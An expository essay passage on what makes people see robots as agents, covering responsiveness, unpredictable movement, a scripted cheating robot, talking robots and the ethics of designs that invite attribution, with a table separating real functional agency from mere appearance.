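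A quick response can even make a robot seem less like an agent. Rozendaal and Levillain's lamp followed a woman's hand gestures and moved to light her notepad. It scored highest for sociability and, narrowly, for responsiveness, but by far the lowest for agency. The lamp did exactly what the woman wanted, so she appeared to be in control. The Roomba scored almost as high for responsiveness and much higher for agency, but it was responding to furniture and nobody was giving it orders.

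### Movement that people cannot predict

Things often seem alive when they change speed or direction without a visible cause. Adam Waytz and colleagues studied unpredictability more generally in 2010 and found that people who said their computers malfunctioned more often were also more likely to say the computers seemed to have minds of their own. People also attributed more of a mind to gadgets described as unpredictable. Waytz and colleagues attribute this to people's wish to understand and control their surroundings, which leads them to think of a thing as having intentions when they have no better way to make sense of it.

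On Dennett's view, unpredictable behavior is not enough to justify the intentional stance. A computer that crashes at random may seem to have a mind of its own, but its owner can't predict the next crash by working out what the computer wants.

Small variations in timing can have a similar effect. In 2022 Francesca Ciardo and colleagues had people do a button-pressing task beside iCub. Sometimes a person in another room controlled the robot's presses, and sometimes a program did, with reaction times that varied as widely as a human's. People recognised the human controller more often than chance, but when the program was in control, they could not reliably tell that it was a program. So variability can make a machine's behaviour pass for a person's, but participants were judging who controlled iCub, not whether iCub itself had goals.

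Too much variation may make a robot seem less intelligent. Scheunemann and colleagues set their first learning ball to adapt very quickly, and they think this made it too unpredictable and contributed to its lower ratings for intelligence. Some participants preferred the frozen robot because its behaviour was stable. To make a robot seem like a competent agent, designers should probably give it varied movement with a recognisable purpose, such as trying a second route when a chair blocks the first.

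### Cheating and suspicious gifts

In 2010 Elaine Short and colleagues had a humanoid robot called Nico play rock-paper-scissors against people. In one condition it played fairly, in another it sometimes lost but announced that it had won, and in a third it sometimes changed its hand after seeing its opponent's. People were more socially engaged with the robot when it cheated, and attributed more mental states to it. They tended to see the false announcements as a malfunction and the changes of hand as deliberate cheating.

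Both kinds of cheating broke the rules, so surprise alone is unlikely to explain this difference. When Nico changed its hand from paper to rock, it beat its opponent's scissors, so people could explain the change by supposing that the robot wanted to win. A wrong announcement could also help Nico win, but a fault in its software or vision would explain the error equally well.

The researchers had programmed the robot to change its hand on certain rounds, so the cheating was not evidence that it had decided to cheat. The cheating would have been evidence of a goal if the robot had learned to cheat because cheating won games, and had stopped when it no longer helped.

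People may also suspect a robot of having a motive when it is too generous. *Too good to be true* found that people turned down gifts from robots because they inferred bad intentions. Refusing a gift is better evidence of attributed agency than a friendly greeting, because it means giving something up. However, people may have suspected the researchers or owners behind the robot rather than the robot itself.

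### Robots that talk

Conversation alone can lead people to see a machine as a person. Nyholm recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had long exchanges with the language model LaMDA and became convinced that it was a sentient person. LaMDA had no body, face or movements. Some commentators took Lemoine's transcripts as evidence that such systems can easily mislead people.

A robot doesn't need to speak for people to treat it as an agent. Fujisaki, Kurata and Asao (2007), in *Children's Understanding of "Talking" vs. "Action" Robot Dogs*, filmed 53 pairs of children aged five and six as they played for five minutes with one of two robot dogs. DOG.COM spoke in human words, while AIBO made electronic sounds and moved smoothly. The children communicated well with both. The six-year-olds spoke to the robots more often than the five-year-olds did, and more of them described AIBO in mental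 terms. The two dogs differed in both speech and movement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

Language models now let robots hold conversations that nobody has scripted, but it is unclear how much this adds to attributed agency. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) tested a robot that talks people through repairing it. Participants connected wires according to its spoken instructions and checked whether a lamp came on. The researchers compared the results with an earlier online study that had used the same software:

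| Measure | Online | Physical robot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social presence | 5.55 | 4.09 | 0.0005 |
| Trust and competence | 5.74 | 4.87 | 0.037 |
| Helpfulness | 4.21 | 4.60 | 0.37 |
| Perceived understanding | 4.21 | 4.25 | 0.89 |

The robot was just as helpful in person as online but felt less like a social being, contrary to what most research on physical presence would predict. *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), a companion paper, attributes this to the difficulty of the task. Online, people dragged and dropped pictures of wires. With the physical robot, they had to handle real connectors and may have worried about electric shocks.

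This explanation is reasonable, and it makes the comparison weak evidence about physical presence, because the task changed along with the setting. The companion paper reports an effect size of only 0.06 for social presence, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of almost one and a half points and such a low p value. Neither paper compares free conversation with scripted speech, which would be the most direct test of what a language model adds.

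Speech also gives observers a new way to misjudge a robot's goals. A home robot might say "I came because I wanted to see you" even if the language model that produced the sentence had no access to the program that drives the wheels. The family would still have to test the robot's behaviour to find out whether company was its goal.

### Introductions and explanations

What people hear or see before they meet a robot can matter as much as its design. In Pascolini and colleagues' experiment, people attributed less of a mind to Cozmo if they had seen the experimenter controlling it. Scheunemann and colleagues suspect that a different introduction would have changed the results of their first experiment. They told participants to stop the ball-shaped robot from falling, but could have said that it sometimes came to the edge to seek attention. They decided against this because it would have biased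 participants' views of what the robot could do.

People may still see a robot as an agent when they understand how it makes decisions. In experiments published in 2017, Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson had observers watch a small wheeled robot, either in person or on video, and showed some of them a live display of its decision-making. The display greatly improved their understanding of what the robot was doing, but it did not reduce how intelligent they thought it was. In one condition, the people who saw the display were more likely to say that the robot was thinking.

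Showing how a robot decides has a different effect from revealing that someone else decides for it. When people could see Cozmo's operator, they had another explanation for its movements, so they had less reason to attribute them to the robot. A display of the robot's own goals and priorities may instead confirm that it has some. For example, if a home robot's screen showed "charge battery" replacing "greet guest" as the active goal, a guest would learn that a program controlled the robot, but would also have better grounds for saying that it left the hall in order to charge.

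### Whether inviting attribution is deceptive

Designers often choose these features because they know how people will respond, and some philosophers regard this as deception. Nyholm describes the dispute. Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that a relationship can be meaningful only if both sides can feel affection and concern for each other. Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that a robot that appears to return favours is deceptive, because it cannot truly reciprocate and uses the appearance of doing so to gain acceptance. Critics have also accused the makers of Sophia, a humanoid that has appeared on talk shows, of greatly overstating how advanced its artificial intelligence is.

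Many roboticists think that treating machines as if they were human helps people interact with them. Clark and Fischer's account of robots as depictions offers a way to defend this against the charge of deception. A ventriloquist doesn't deceive an audience that knows how the act works, and Beth was likewise not deceived when she raised her glass to a robot with no arms.

This defence works only for people who know they are playing along. Lemoine evidently did not think he was, and a person with dementia might be unable to tell. *Knowledge Isn't Power* says that people's reactions to moving robots come partly from an instinct for detecting other creatures and possible threats. If so, telling people that a robot is a machine may not stop them from reacting to it, which makes informed consent harder to obtain. But people can react instinctively without holding a false belief, as they do when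 they flinch at a monster in a horror film.

Whether a feature deceives people depends on what it leads them to believe. If a robot starts coming to the kitchen at eight because the family now eats at eight, people who conclude that it can adapt are right, unless it is only replaying changes from another household. Even if the robot does learn, they would be wrong to conclude from its punctuality that it is fond of them. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a robot as an agent in the weak functional sense and still deceive its customers about affection, which is what concerns van Wynsberghe and the Sparrows.

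False impressions do the most harm when people rely on them. Cozmo's deliberate mistakes are harmless in a toy, but similar ones would be dangerous in a robot that reminded someone to take medicine. Nyholm describes an imaginary care robot that a company presents as able to look after an elderly woman. It gives her bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print stating that customers use the robot at their own risk. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* warns that people can also become attached to a robot and grieve when someone takes it away. This might happen even if they never held a false belief about the robot, so honesty alone does not answer every ethical objection.

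### Features that change what a robot can do

Most of the features that influence observers could also contribute to functional agency, but only in certain forms:

| Feature | When it bears on functional agency | When it changes only appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Experience changes how the robot pursues its goals | The robot replays recorded changes or unlocks behaviours on a schedule |
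| Physical body | Sensors and motors let the robot perceive, act and learn | The same robot appears in the room and not on a screen |
| Human-like form | Hands or legs let it do things it otherwise couldn't | A face or a human outline is only decoration |
| Gaze | Turning its head gives its camera a better view | Animated eyes move but cannot see |
| Timely response | The robot uses what it senses to pursue a goal | Someone's approach sets off a recorded wave |
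| Varied movement | The robot is exploring or looking for another route | A program adds random variation |
| Errors and cheating | The robot has learned that breaking a rule serves its goal | A designer has scripted the mistake |
| Speech | The robot uses what people tell it to decide what to do | Its words have no connection with its actions |

The way people introduce a robot affects only whether it seems like an agent, unless the introduction also changes how people treat the robot and therefore what it can learn. For example, a guest who has heard that a robot is clever may show it more objects.

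The family can test each feature of their robot by asking whether, without it, the robot would still adjust when dinner moved to eight. The learning robot would still change the time of its visits if they covered its face or turned off its voice, but it would not if it couldn't learn, however warmly it greeted everyone. A robot that replayed another household's changes might impress guests for an evening, but it would start coming at eight only if that household had happened to move its dinner too.
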